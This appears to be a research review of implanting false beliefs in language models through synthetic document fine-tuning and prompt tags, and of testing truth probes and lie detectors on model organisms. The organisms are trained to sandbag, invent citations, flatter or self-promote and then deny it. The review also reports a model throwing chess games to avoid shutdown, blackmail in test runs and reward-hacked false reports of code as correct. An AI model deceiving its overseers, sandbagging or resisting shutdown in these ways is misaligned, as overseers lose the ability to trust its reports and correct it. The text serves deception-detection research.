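Researchers can train a model on thousands of texts that treat a false claim as true, rather than using a system prompt to ask it to talk as if the claim were true. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they pick the claim, have one language model write the texts, and train another model on them.

Training a model on a false claim is the cleanest test of whether it keeps its representation of the truth. Researchers choose a claim they know is false, so they can check whether the original model rejected it and whether the trained model still represents it as false. Nobody has asked the trained model to play a role, so if a truth probe rates the claim as true, role-play is a less likely explanation than it was when Llama played Darwin.

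### How to implant a false claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It supplies evidence for the claim and settles awkward consequences, such as whether a year would be just as long under a different law of gravity.
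2. A language model lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It then thinks of specific documents, writes them in full and revises each one.
3. The researchers put the same short marker in front of every document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
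4. They train the model to predict the text of 40,000 documents and 40,000 web pages, though not the marker itself.

The documents average about 500 tokens, so each claim gets about 20 million tokens of support. Belief usually starts to appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The documents need to state the claim plainly and agree with the description of the imagined world, but looking realistic or citing credible institutions hardly matters.

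Slocum and colleagues compared this with two methods that require less computation. One was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 that Anthropic's Claude wrote for each claim. The other was AlphaEdit, which changes individual associations directly in the model's weights, for example by replacing 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes.

They sorted the claims into four classes by how hard they expected each one to be to implant.

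| Class | Claims | Example | What the model has already learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The Syrian uprising of December 2024 failed | Nothing about the event |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voted in 2022 to remove abortion protections | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Background knowledge that counts against the claim |
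| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history that contradicts it |

Claims in the first row can't show that a model has stopped representing the truth, because the model never represented it. The other three classes are better tests.

Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth, which covers how far an implanted claim generalises, whether it holds up when challenged, and how closely its internal representation resembles that of genuine knowledge. Such tests can also help detect deception.

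### Hot ovens and weak gravity

Two of the egregious claims show how differently a model can treat falsehoods implanted in the same way. One is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, which conflicts with many recipes. The other is that the force of gravity between two masses is $F = Gm_1m_2/r^3$, with a cube in place of the usual square, which conflicts with most of physics. Under that law, doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter, and a slight nudge would send a planet spiralling away from its orbit.

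Both claims generalised. To test the one about cakes, Slocum and colleagues asked the model for code for a smart oven, advice on temperature safety in commercial bakeries, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run because heat wears them out. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Across all the claims, system prompts and synthetic documents influenced reasoning several steps removed from the claim, but AlphaEdit mostly didn't.

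Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would keep believing false claims it had been given in a system prompt or trained on through synthetic documents. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The model often abandoned claims from a system prompt but kept most of those from synthetic documents, and the trained model often tried to persuade its opponent.

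Longer reasoning made little difference either. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, trained on the claim about cakes, reasoned for nearly 1,000 tokens, noted that 350°F was common advice, and still chose 450°F. Across six claims, models changed their position partway through their reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues point out that this may only mean nobody has yet trained models to question their beliefs.

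The false law of gravity held up less well. The model used it to solve problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so the weights still encoded the correct law. A probe could test whether the model also represented the correct law while using the false one.

Another test makes it less likely that these models were pretending. Slocum and colleagues put models in situations where acting on the false claim would cause real harm. Models told to pretend the claim was true often stopped pretending. The models trained on documents were much more likely to stand by subtle claims and false versions of recent events.

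### What the probes detected

Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on layer 35 of each altered model, using 200 true and false answers to questions unrelated to the implanted claim. They then applied the probe to multiple-choice answers about the claim and counted the claim as implanted only when the probe misclassified both answers, for example by labeling "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false.

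By this measure, training on synthetic documents succeeded for most claims outside the egregious class. A lie detector built on such a probe would label the model honest when it stated the falsehood and dishonest when it told the truth.

But system prompts were almost as effective as training on documents at making the probe rate false claims as true, even though the model often abandoned the prompted claims when challenged. The probe may have been detecting whether a claim fits the context, which is also a problem for the experiments with characters. Prompting the model to doubt what it had learned lowered the probe's ratings of prompted claims more than its ratings of claims from documents. The probe also made many errors on the original model when statements were in ordinary chat format, so its results in that format are harder to interpret.

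Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any single direction in activation space could expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. Without the implanted true claims, the probe could have done well just by recognising any claim that came from synthetic documents.

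This adversarial probe correctly classified the subtle and egregious falsehoods. It failed on all the claims about events after the cutoff and on three of the five about events before it. Those three are the best evidence that training can remove the internal mark of falsehood from a claim the model previously had reason to reject. The probe may have missed a remaining mark, though, because it was linear and read only layer 15. When Slocum and colleagues left out the implanted true claims, so that the probe could also use traces of synthetic text, it caught more of the claims about events before the cutoff but still none about later events.

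The adversarial probe's success on the other claims doesn't show that the model disbelieved them. To find out what the probe was detecting, Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction $d_i$ and tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. The dot product $w \cdot d_i$ of this direction with the probe's weights $w$ shows whether the feature pushes the probe toward "true" or "false". Some of the features with the strongest effect are listed below.

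| What the feature responds to | Alignment with "true" |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported ideas | −0.29 |
| "What if" questions that defy physics | −0.26 |
| Cautious or traditional choices | +0.31 |
| Labels such as "true" and "false" | +0.33 |
| Things that are normal or typical | +0.34 |

The first two rows are what we would expect if the model still represented the claims as false. The third suggests that it may have represented some of them as hypothetical. But the features for normal and traditional things have little to do with truth. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe learned to associate surprise with falsehood. That would require the documents about false claims to express more surprise than those about true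 claims, which came from the same procedure. If they did, the probe could flag a claim that the model represented as true.

### Learning a claim or learning to pretend

Slocum and colleagues also tried starting every training document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened belief only in the egregious claims. When asked, the model could easily identify documents with such a warning as false, but it still learned from them.

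An instruction to pretend had a very different effect. In this version, each training conversation had a system prompt that described the false world and told the model to act as if it were real. When Slocum and colleagues removed the prompt after training, the model no longer believed the claim. They think the training affected a role the model was playing and left its usual character unchanged. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' results with coherent false worlds suggest the same thing.

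Two models trained on data with much the same content can learn to make the same false statement, but only one of them may come to believe it. A developer who knows only that a model's training data contained a falsehood can't tell whether the model will believe it.

### A model that believes its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to produce a single model that believes any claim placed inside a special tag in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, each preceded by a tag containing the claim the document supported. They included some true claims so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, and some ordinary requests so that it would ignore the tag when it was irrelevant.

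They then tested claims that had not appeared in training. A response counted toward the belief rate if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

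The same generator wrote the training and test claims, which probably helped. On claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 to about 0.6 as the number of training claims grew from 100 to 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed the tagged claim about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without naming the prompt as the source. It had mostly learned to go along with the tag, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that larger models believed ordinary synthetic documents at least as strongly as smaller ones did.

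Qwen3-8B, trained to believe its prompt, answered questions about a claim's consequences nearly as well as models trained on that one claim, except for events after the cutoff. It abandoned the claim more often than those models did when a user disputed it. In one set of conversations, a user twice insisted that the claim was wrong, and the model still asserted it at the end of 47% of them, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

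Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. This raised the rate under pressure to 55%. But they warn that the reward was almost the same as their main measure of belief, so the model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more. In one failed run, for example, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and reached a belief rate of 1.0. Any other test of belief, including a truth probe, would also become harder to trust if developers trained against it.

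### Reading falsity from the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations, because its behaviour alone could mislead them. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns an activation vector into a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

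At the last layer, a model multiplies its activation vector by a matrix $W_U$ to give every token in its vocabulary a score. An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to an earlier layer, which works only if both layers use the same coordinates. The Jacobian lens first translates between them. For layer $\ell$, it uses the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t,$$

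which records how a small change in the activations at token $t$ affects the last layer at that token and later ones. The average runs over tokens and many different texts, so that it captures what an activation generally leads the model to say and not its effect in one particular sentence. The word scores for an activation $h_\ell$ are then

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right).$$

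Suppose that vectors had two entries, that the last layer used the first entry for "true" and the second for "false", and that the layers between layer $\ell$ and the last layer swapped the two. The logit lens would decode the vector (2, 0) at layer $\ell$ as "true". Multiplying by $J_\ell$ first would give (0, 2), which correctly decodes as "false".

Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten words at each position were terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The counts are averages over layers 16 to 28, taken just after the tagged claim.

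| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe its prompt | False, not seen in training | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe its prompt | True | 0.010 |

The original model reacted to false claims but barely to true ones. A model trained on one false claim stopped reacting to that claim but still reacted to others. The model trained to treat its prompt as true reacted no more to false claims than to true ones, and the results were similar while it wrote its answer.

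Training might have changed the activations so much that the lens no longer worked. Sutradhar and Roger checked this by fitting a new lens to each trained model, which made almost no difference. They also put false statements in the system prompt without the tag. The count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones, so training had removed the reaction to false statements inside the tag and weakened it in general.

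The lens finds only concepts that the model could express in a single token, so it could also miss a record of falsity in some other form. Sutradhar and Roger's English word list doesn't include "fictional" or "pretend", although Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's activations marked its responses as fictional when it played another character. Before reinforcement learning, a claim's count of falsity words also didn't predict whether the model would defend the claim under pressure (the correlation was 0.03). After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, meaning that the model more readily gave up claims that produced more falsity words.

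Even so, this model shows how a test set of lies could be mislabeled. In Sutradhar and Roger's checks, training at the rate they chose did not make the model believe the false claims when the tag was absent. A researcher who used neutral elicitation would therefore conclude that the model knew the truth, and would label the answer it gave when the tag was present as a lie. If the lens is right, the model didn't represent the claim as false in that context, and a lie detector that didn't flag the answer would be correct.

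### Which falsehoods keep a mark

Slocum and colleagues had more success implanting claims that the original model already treated as more likely, and this prior likelihood explained roughly 60% of the variation on most of their tests. The falsehoods most likely to stop registering as false are therefore those that little else in the model contradicts, such as a false account of a recent event. Once they do, a truth probe will classify them as true. The probe is right not to flag these sincere falsehoods as lies, but it also won't warn the user that the information is false.

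Claims that contradict basic knowledge tend to remain distinguishable from true statements in the model's representations, so a truth probe is more likely to flag them, even when the model acts on them. An ordinary probe usually classifies subtle technical falsehoods as true, while an adversarial probe usually classifies them as false, so the result depends on the probe's training. Since the adversarial probe may be responding to how surprising a statement is rather than its falsity, an investigator would need other evidence before calling the statement a lie.

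These experiments mostly implanted claims about the outside world, but Sutradhar and Roger also used the tag to tell Qwen3.6-27B that a test scenario was a real deployment. The model used blackmail in 8 of 120 runs, compared with 13 of 120 without the claim, which is not a clear change. They don't claim that the model believed the deployment was real.

Implanting one falsehood can also affect how a model treats others, much as emergent misalignment shifted truth probes on subjects outside the training data. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether names referred to something real or fictional. For invented names such as "orrenite", supposedly a mineral, the average probability of "real" was 0.008 in the original model and 0.343 in models trained on a single false claim. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, truth probes showed that a model with 3 billion parameters had also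 changed its beliefs about unrelated control statements. A model with 8 billion parameters kept its beliefs about most of the control statements but did not always extend the false claim to related statements. Such side effects could also affect the reference statements that a developer needs to recalibrate a truth probe.

The experimenters implanted all these beliefs, using large numbers of documents that asserted the falsehood or took it for granted. No model acquired its belief because the belief helped it deceive someone. Training that rewards a misleading answer needn't include any text that presents the falsehood as fact.

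## Whether models trained to deny a hidden behaviour know that they are lying

Researchers often test lie detectors on model organisms, which they have trained to do something, such as invent citations, and to deny it when asked. Such a model has been trained on its false denials but not on documents that present them as fact, so it has had less chance to come to believe them than a model with an implanted falsehood. It may still not be lying, because it could have learned the denial as a conditioned response without representing that it invents citations. When a detector misses the denial, either the detector is weak or the model was not lying.

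The score alone can't settle which. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of $A$ on real lies, but a share $m$ of the statements labeled as lies are not lies and score like honest statements. The measured AUROC is then

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-m)A + \frac{m}{2}.$$

A result of 0.75 could come from a mediocre detector tested only on real lies ($A = 0.75$, $m = 0$) or from a perfect detector tested on supposed lies, half of which are not lies ($A = 1$, $m = 0.5$).

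High scores can be ambiguous too. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Probes built only from "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" predicted the misbehaviour with AUROCs above 0.99. Smith and colleagues take this result as a hint that the trigger merely set off a reflex, in which case the probes scored well even though the models had no deceptive plan to detect.

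### Proving the belief is itself lie detection

To label a denial as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite. But any method that shows this is already a kind of lie detector. Cooney and colleagues point out that a test can therefore include only lies that some method can expose in at least one setting, which leaves out the best-hidden lies. Making a belief readable by one method may also make it easier for other methods to read, and test scores would then overstate how well those methods detect lies that nobody had arranged to verify.

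Smith and colleagues had hoped that fine-tuning would get around the problem, but concluded that it doesn't. Researchers who train a belief into a model know what they meant it to believe, but they still have to check whether it does, using the same methods they would use on any other model. If they have also trained the model to hide the belief, they can't rely on asking it.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a FAR.AI model organism that uses the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question. The model denied this convincingly under interrogation but admitted it when given a password, so FAR.AI thinks it is reasonable to say that the model knows its goal. However, the password changes the context, and the model may represent the goal when given the password but not while denying it. The admission could even be a second conditioned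 response.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence of belief in most of them.

| Family | What the models do | Evidence that they believe they do it |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Underperform unless the prompt contains a password | None beyond the behaviour |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password | None beyond the behaviour |
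| AuditBench | Show one of 14 hidden behaviours and resist confessing | None beyond the behaviour |
| Taboo | Give hints about a secret word but never say it | The hints identify a word that was never in the training data |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follow an encoded instruction and deny being able to decode it | They follow the instruction, though its decoded form was never in the training data |
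| Soft-Trigger | Underperform when the prompt contains a phrase from a certain group | New phrases from the group also work |
| Gender Secret | Assume the user's gender and deny knowing it | Their answers fit that gender on new questions |

The models in the Sandbagging Auditing Games probably don't think of themselves as underperforming on purpose, according to their developers. There is better evidence that the Taboo, Secret Side Constraint and Soft-Trigger models know they are lying, but Cooney and colleagues think these models could have learned regularities between prompts and outputs without representing the secret.

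Many of these organisms started as Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably even before it is trained to hide something, so their false denials are weak evidence of concealment. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version 22 yes/no questions, mostly about its objectives, and it made four false confessions, including one to having a hidden objective. When asked about four AuditBench behaviours that it doesn't have, it confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two Qwen models never exceeded 2.5%.

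### Thirteen organisms that write down what they know

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 organisms of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, covering seven behaviours. Four come from AuditBench: deflecting requests that would increase animal suffering, flattering Anthropic researchers, inventing citations on AI safety, and self-promotion. The other three are assuming that the user is a woman, assuming that the user is a man, and deliberately failing maths questions asked in English.

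For each behaviour, Cooney and colleagues wrote a system prompt that described it and told the model to deny it. Claude wrote about 2,000 questions, the original model answered them under the prompt, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the answers. The researchers then removed the prompt and trained the model on the questions and corrected answers. One of the resulting models writes in its reasoning that the user is female, and uses feminine forms when it translates "I was very pleased with the trip" into French. If the user asks whether it knows their gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does, but replies that it doesn't.

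Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a denial as a lie only if the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief. That reasoning is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because the system prompt had told the model to write that it knew the user's gender before denying it. Training therefore taught the model to produce the sentence "I know the user is female", which could be as much a conditioned response as the denial. In their published examples, some models even quote instructions from the system prompt after it has been removed.

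Cooney and colleagues recognised this risk and tested whether the beliefs affected answers to new kinds of question, such as translations that depend on the speaker's gender. The organisms based on Qwen 3.5 acted on the intended gender in 60% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The researchers didn't expect 100%, since many of the questions could be answered well without assuming a gender. An earlier Gender Secret organism meant to believe the user was female assumed a man 23% of the time, and an earlier version meant to believe the user was male did so 49% of the time. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including puzzles that disguised the maths in words.

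The translations are good evidence that the gender organisms hold some general information about the user, because that information changes what they do. The maths result is less convincing because it is a count of statements that the organism was trained to make in its reasoning. The organism also made those statements while solving problems, so they don't show whether it represents its own underperformance when someone asks about it in conversation.

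### The fall from prompted to trained lies

For comparison, Cooney and colleagues built a large test of prompted lies called Varied Deception. It pairs trivia questions with 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying, and keeps only questions the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. They tried four detectors: the Apollo probe, their own follow-up probe Did-You-Lie, a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions asked after the suspected lie, and a judge model given the whole transcript, including the reasoning.

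On prompted lies, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Across 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between a model's capability and a detector's balanced accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The trend was least regular for Did-You-Lie, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 on Qwen 3.5 27B but only 0.73 on the more capable Kimi K2.6.

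Trained lies were much harder. The table gives medians for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning as text.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The threshold explains part of the Apollo probe's drop in performance. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly well, but few lies scored above the threshold for flagging.

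To test whether training caused the failures, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender organisms' system prompts to a Qwen model that hadn't been fine-tuned. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than chance in balanced accuracy, so they fail on this kind of lie even without training. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, so fine-tuning must have caused its later failure. Fine-tuning could have moved the signal somewhere the probe doesn't measure, or left no belief to detect. Did-You-Lie's AUROC fell from 0.87 on prompted lies to 0.75 on trained ones. The same drop would occur if it detected both kinds equally well but about a third of the labeled trained lies weren't lies.

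The judge model kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That figure is inflated because the judge reads the reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues had included only lies whose reasoning showed the belief. Nobody had trained the model organisms to keep their secret out of the reasoning either. Smith and colleagues note more broadly that a test based on such labels can't distinguish a detector of deception in general from one that detects only deception the model has put into words.

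How much these failures matter depends on what a detector is for. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope, that detectors can be one auditing tool among many, and a strong hope, that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. One such claim would be that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. A detector that responds to general misbehaviour is good enough for the weak hope, so its testers need only show that a model organism misbehaves, but testing a detector for the strong hope requires showing what the organism believes.

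There are reasons to care about each. Harm matters whatever the model believes, and a model could have a bad goal that it would be unable to report even if it were honest. But a model that pursues a complicated plan across many conversations probably has to know what it is doing, and evidence that it holds the goal predicts future attempts better than one bad action, which might be a mistake. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope far out of reach of current methods and the weak one plausible.

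### Better probes on the same organisms

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on the seven organisms based on Qwen 3.6. They asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about goals that only the other organisms had, so that it gave both false and honest denials. They kept a false denial only if the organism's reasoning showed the goal. Then they removed the reasoning and computed the axial probe's contrast score on the question "Did you respond truthfully?", as they had for censored answers.

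They also trained an eighth organism, which recommends a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers. They checked the probe against the self-report score and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text. The first four columns of numbers are AUROCs, and the last is the share of lies that the probe caught with at most 2% false alarms.

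| Hidden behaviour | Probe | Self-report | Oracle | Probe, after an example of the behaviour | Lies caught by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects requests that harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 17% |
| Fails maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 5% |
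| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 48% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 25% |
| Recommends Bird Labs | 0.997 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 94% |

The probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 on five of the eight organisms. But an auditor who could tolerate few false alarms would miss most of the lies from a typical organism, since the probe caught a median of 40%.

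The probe's weakness as a detector better explains its lower scores on the gender organisms. The self-report score, which comes from the organism's answer probabilities, separated lies from honest denials far better than the probe, so the organism's activations evidently contained information that the probe did not use. On the other organisms, the probe had no consistent advantage over self-report.

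### Why the two studies differ

Did-You-Lie's score of 0.65 is a balanced accuracy, while the axial probe's score of 0.90 or more is an AUROC, so comparing them exaggerates the disagreement. In a closer comparison by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the median AUROC on the seven shared behaviours was 0.75 for Did-You-Lie and 0.94 for the axial probe.

But the transcripts in that comparison included the organism's reasoning. A probe that reads a denial right after the sentence "I know the user is female" has an easier task than one that reads the denial alone. With the reasoning removed, the axial probe's median on the same seven organisms is 0.90. Almost all of its advantage over Did-You-Lie is on the AuditBench behaviours, where it averages 0.92 against about 0.74. The two are about equal on the gender organisms (0.82 and 0.83), and the axial probe is worse on the maths organism (0.63 against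 0.74). Did-You-Lie also had some help from reasoning, since the organisms could reason before answering its follow-up question.

Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that probe architecture explains between 0.09 and the full 0.19 of the gap, depending on which layer a simpler probe reads. They haven't separated the other causes. Their training set was far more varied than Did-You-Lie's questions about cities, and they used different honest answers for comparison. Cooney and colleagues also averaged over organisms from two base models, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one. Still, the AuditBench results suggest that Did-You-Lie missed a good deal that was detectable.

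A detector could score well by recognising the subject of the hidden behaviour instead of the lie, which would undercut this conclusion. All of an organism's lies concern that subject, its honest denials concern other subjects, and training may have marked the subject in the activations. The eighth organism provides a test of this explanation.

### A denial that is a lie only to some customers

The Bird Labs organism's system prompt includes the user's tier, enterprise or free. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the model to pursue the goal with enterprise customers and deny having it, and to stay close to the original model with free users. On new questions about graphics processors, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers 158 times out of 159 and never to free users. Given a password, it revealed the goal in 99 of 100 enterprise conversations and 1 of 100 free ones. It denied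 having the goal in every valid interrogation on either tier.

The probe's AUROC was 0.997 on the enterprise tier and 0.75 on the free tier. At a threshold that gave 2% false alarms, it caught 94% of the enterprise denials and flagged 2% of the free ones. The weights and the subject of the questions were the same on both tiers, so recognising the subject can't fully explain the enterprise result. It might explain part of it, because 0.75 is well above chance. Either the subject alone raises the score or some trace of the goal remains on the free tier. The probe's AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.83 on the gender organisms are not far above 0.75, and nobody has run the same control on them.

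Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free tier activates a persona that believes it has no hidden goal. Whether its denial is true depends on whether "you" in "Do you have a hidden goal?" refers to the persona, which doesn't promote Bird Labs, or to the model, which does. A developer who asked the question only on the free tier would get a sincere denial and a reassuring probe score, and would be misled about the product. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that, for this reason, auditing a model before release is of limited use until researchers understand personas better.

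### When the labels change on review

Bad labels are a problem for every type of detector. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings designed to make models lie without training them to. In one, a chess-playing model learned that it would be shut down if its rating rose too high, and then chose a losing move and defended it. They looked for candidate lies, meaning answers that contradicted what the model said when asked neutrally. When GPT-5 reviewed these with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently if it appears to be its own, the figure was 46%.

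They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but it stalled at 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, hardly better than asking without any fine-tuning. Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The model may have no access to the cause of its answer. In one setting, earlier examples taught models that a star marked the right option. A model then picked a starred wrong answer and justified it from the content of the question, possibly without any record that the star had mattered.
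- Some of the labeled lies may be reflexes. A model with little confidence in its answer may switch to the user's view because of how the user phrased the question.
- The context may change the belief. A model playing a company's spokesperson may represent the company's account of a product recall as true.

Each of these explanations would mean that some statements labeled as lies weren't lies. As evidence for the first, Hopkins and colleagues point out that models detected lies better when asked about "the AI" in a transcript than when asked about themselves. But this could also happen because a model playing a role avoids stepping out of it. The unstable labels in the self-sycophancy setting support the second explanation for that setting.

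Label errors alone don't explain the failure to transfer. If a quarter of the labels had still been wrong at random after the review, even a perfect detector would have scored only 0.75, but it would have done so on the familiar types too. Any remaining errors must be few or follow a pattern that the detector could learn. The detectors had probably learned what each setting looked like, a simpler explanation that would make them weak whatever the models believed. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on the chess setting, where models also feigned inability, while one trained on factual lies failed on role-play.

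### Finding or excuse?

Hollinsworth and colleagues explain the probe's failure on the maths organism by suggesting that the model may not believe it has a hidden goal when it denies having one. But if a flagged denial counts as a success and an unflagged one is taken to show that the model lacked the belief, no result could count against the probe.

In the Bird Labs case, evidence other than the probe shows that the model doesn't believe the claim on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues designed the model organism so that the two tiers would differ, and its recommendations, its response to the password and its reasoning all confirmed the difference.

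The main evidence about the maths organism comes from two results. The activation oracle also did worst on this organism, catching 6% of its lies with a 2% false alarm rate. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the previous turn contained a maths question and the organism's deliberately wrong answer. This example may have led the organism to represent its own behaviour. If the probe was equally good at detecting lies in both conditions, about 70% of the denials made without the example were not lies.

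Most of the other evidence suggests that the probe is at least partly at fault. The oracle's AUROC was 0.80 and the self-report score's was 0.72, so the activations contained information that the probe missed. Besides reminding the organism, the example puts a wrong answer in the transcript. The denial then contradicts visible text, and the probe was trained mostly on falsehoods of that kind. Hollinsworth and colleagues could check this by giving the original Qwen model the same conversation. If the probe flags the denial there too, it is responding to the transcript and not to a hidden belief.

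The result with the reasoning left in is harder to explain away. The organism had written that it was trained to underperform on English maths and must not reveal it. Hollinsworth and colleagues count reasoning as context, so by their own criteria this was enough to establish belief. Yet the probe's AUROC was only 0.70. They speculate that the score was low because the organism wrote "I am trained to" where other organisms write "I know", but a probe that is this sensitive to wording is a weak detector. They could instead argue that the sentence is a scripted output with no belief behind it, but they used the same kind of sentence to label the other organisms' lies, so those labels would also be in doubt.

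Smith and colleagues suggest studying beliefs that affect more than what a model says about itself. For the maths organism, a researcher could ask in English whether it underperforms and then, in the same conversation, let it choose the language in which to receive an important calculation. If it denied the behaviour but regularly chose Spanish, and the original model did not, that would be good evidence that it knew. A low probe score on the denial would then mean that the probe had missed a lie. If it chose at random, it would be more plausible that the denial was a conditioned response, but a developer who only wanted a warning about the maths would still not have received one.

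## Whether rewards produce false beliefs or concealed lies

Researchers trained the model organisms on example denials. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, and training strengthens the ones that score well, regardless of how the model produced them. A rewarded falsehood could therefore come from lying, biased reasoning or a changed belief.

Suppose a coding agent gets a higher reward whenever it reports that its program is correct, even if the program has a bug that the tests miss. After training, it reports success every time. It may recognise the bug and lie about it. It may rationalise the bug in its reasoning ("no user will ever enter a negative number") while its activations still indicate that the program is faulty. Or training may have changed its representations so that it now represents the faulty program as correct. Rationalisation is the hardest of these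 cases for a lie detector to classify, because leftover information about the fault may not amount to a belief that the program is faulty.

Researchers can't tell a rationalisation from a changed belief by reading the agent's written reasoning, since it could be word for word the same in both cases. They would have to look at the activations and at what the agent does when its success depends on the truth.

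| What reward produced | Written reasoning | Truth probe refitted after training | Choices that depend on the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing lie | May mention the bug | Rates the program as faulty | The agent works around the bug |
| Rationalisation | Argues the bug away | Rates the program as faulty | Could go either way |
| Changed belief | Finds no bug, or argues it away | Rates the program as correct | The agent relies on the program |

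They would also have to check that the original model recognised such bugs. If it never did, the false report is an ordinary error.

Reward might also make a model indifferent to the truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes an index of this. Let $p$ be the model's internal belief in a statement and $y$ its claim, 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The index is

$$BI = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_{p,y=1}-\mu_{p,y=0}}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

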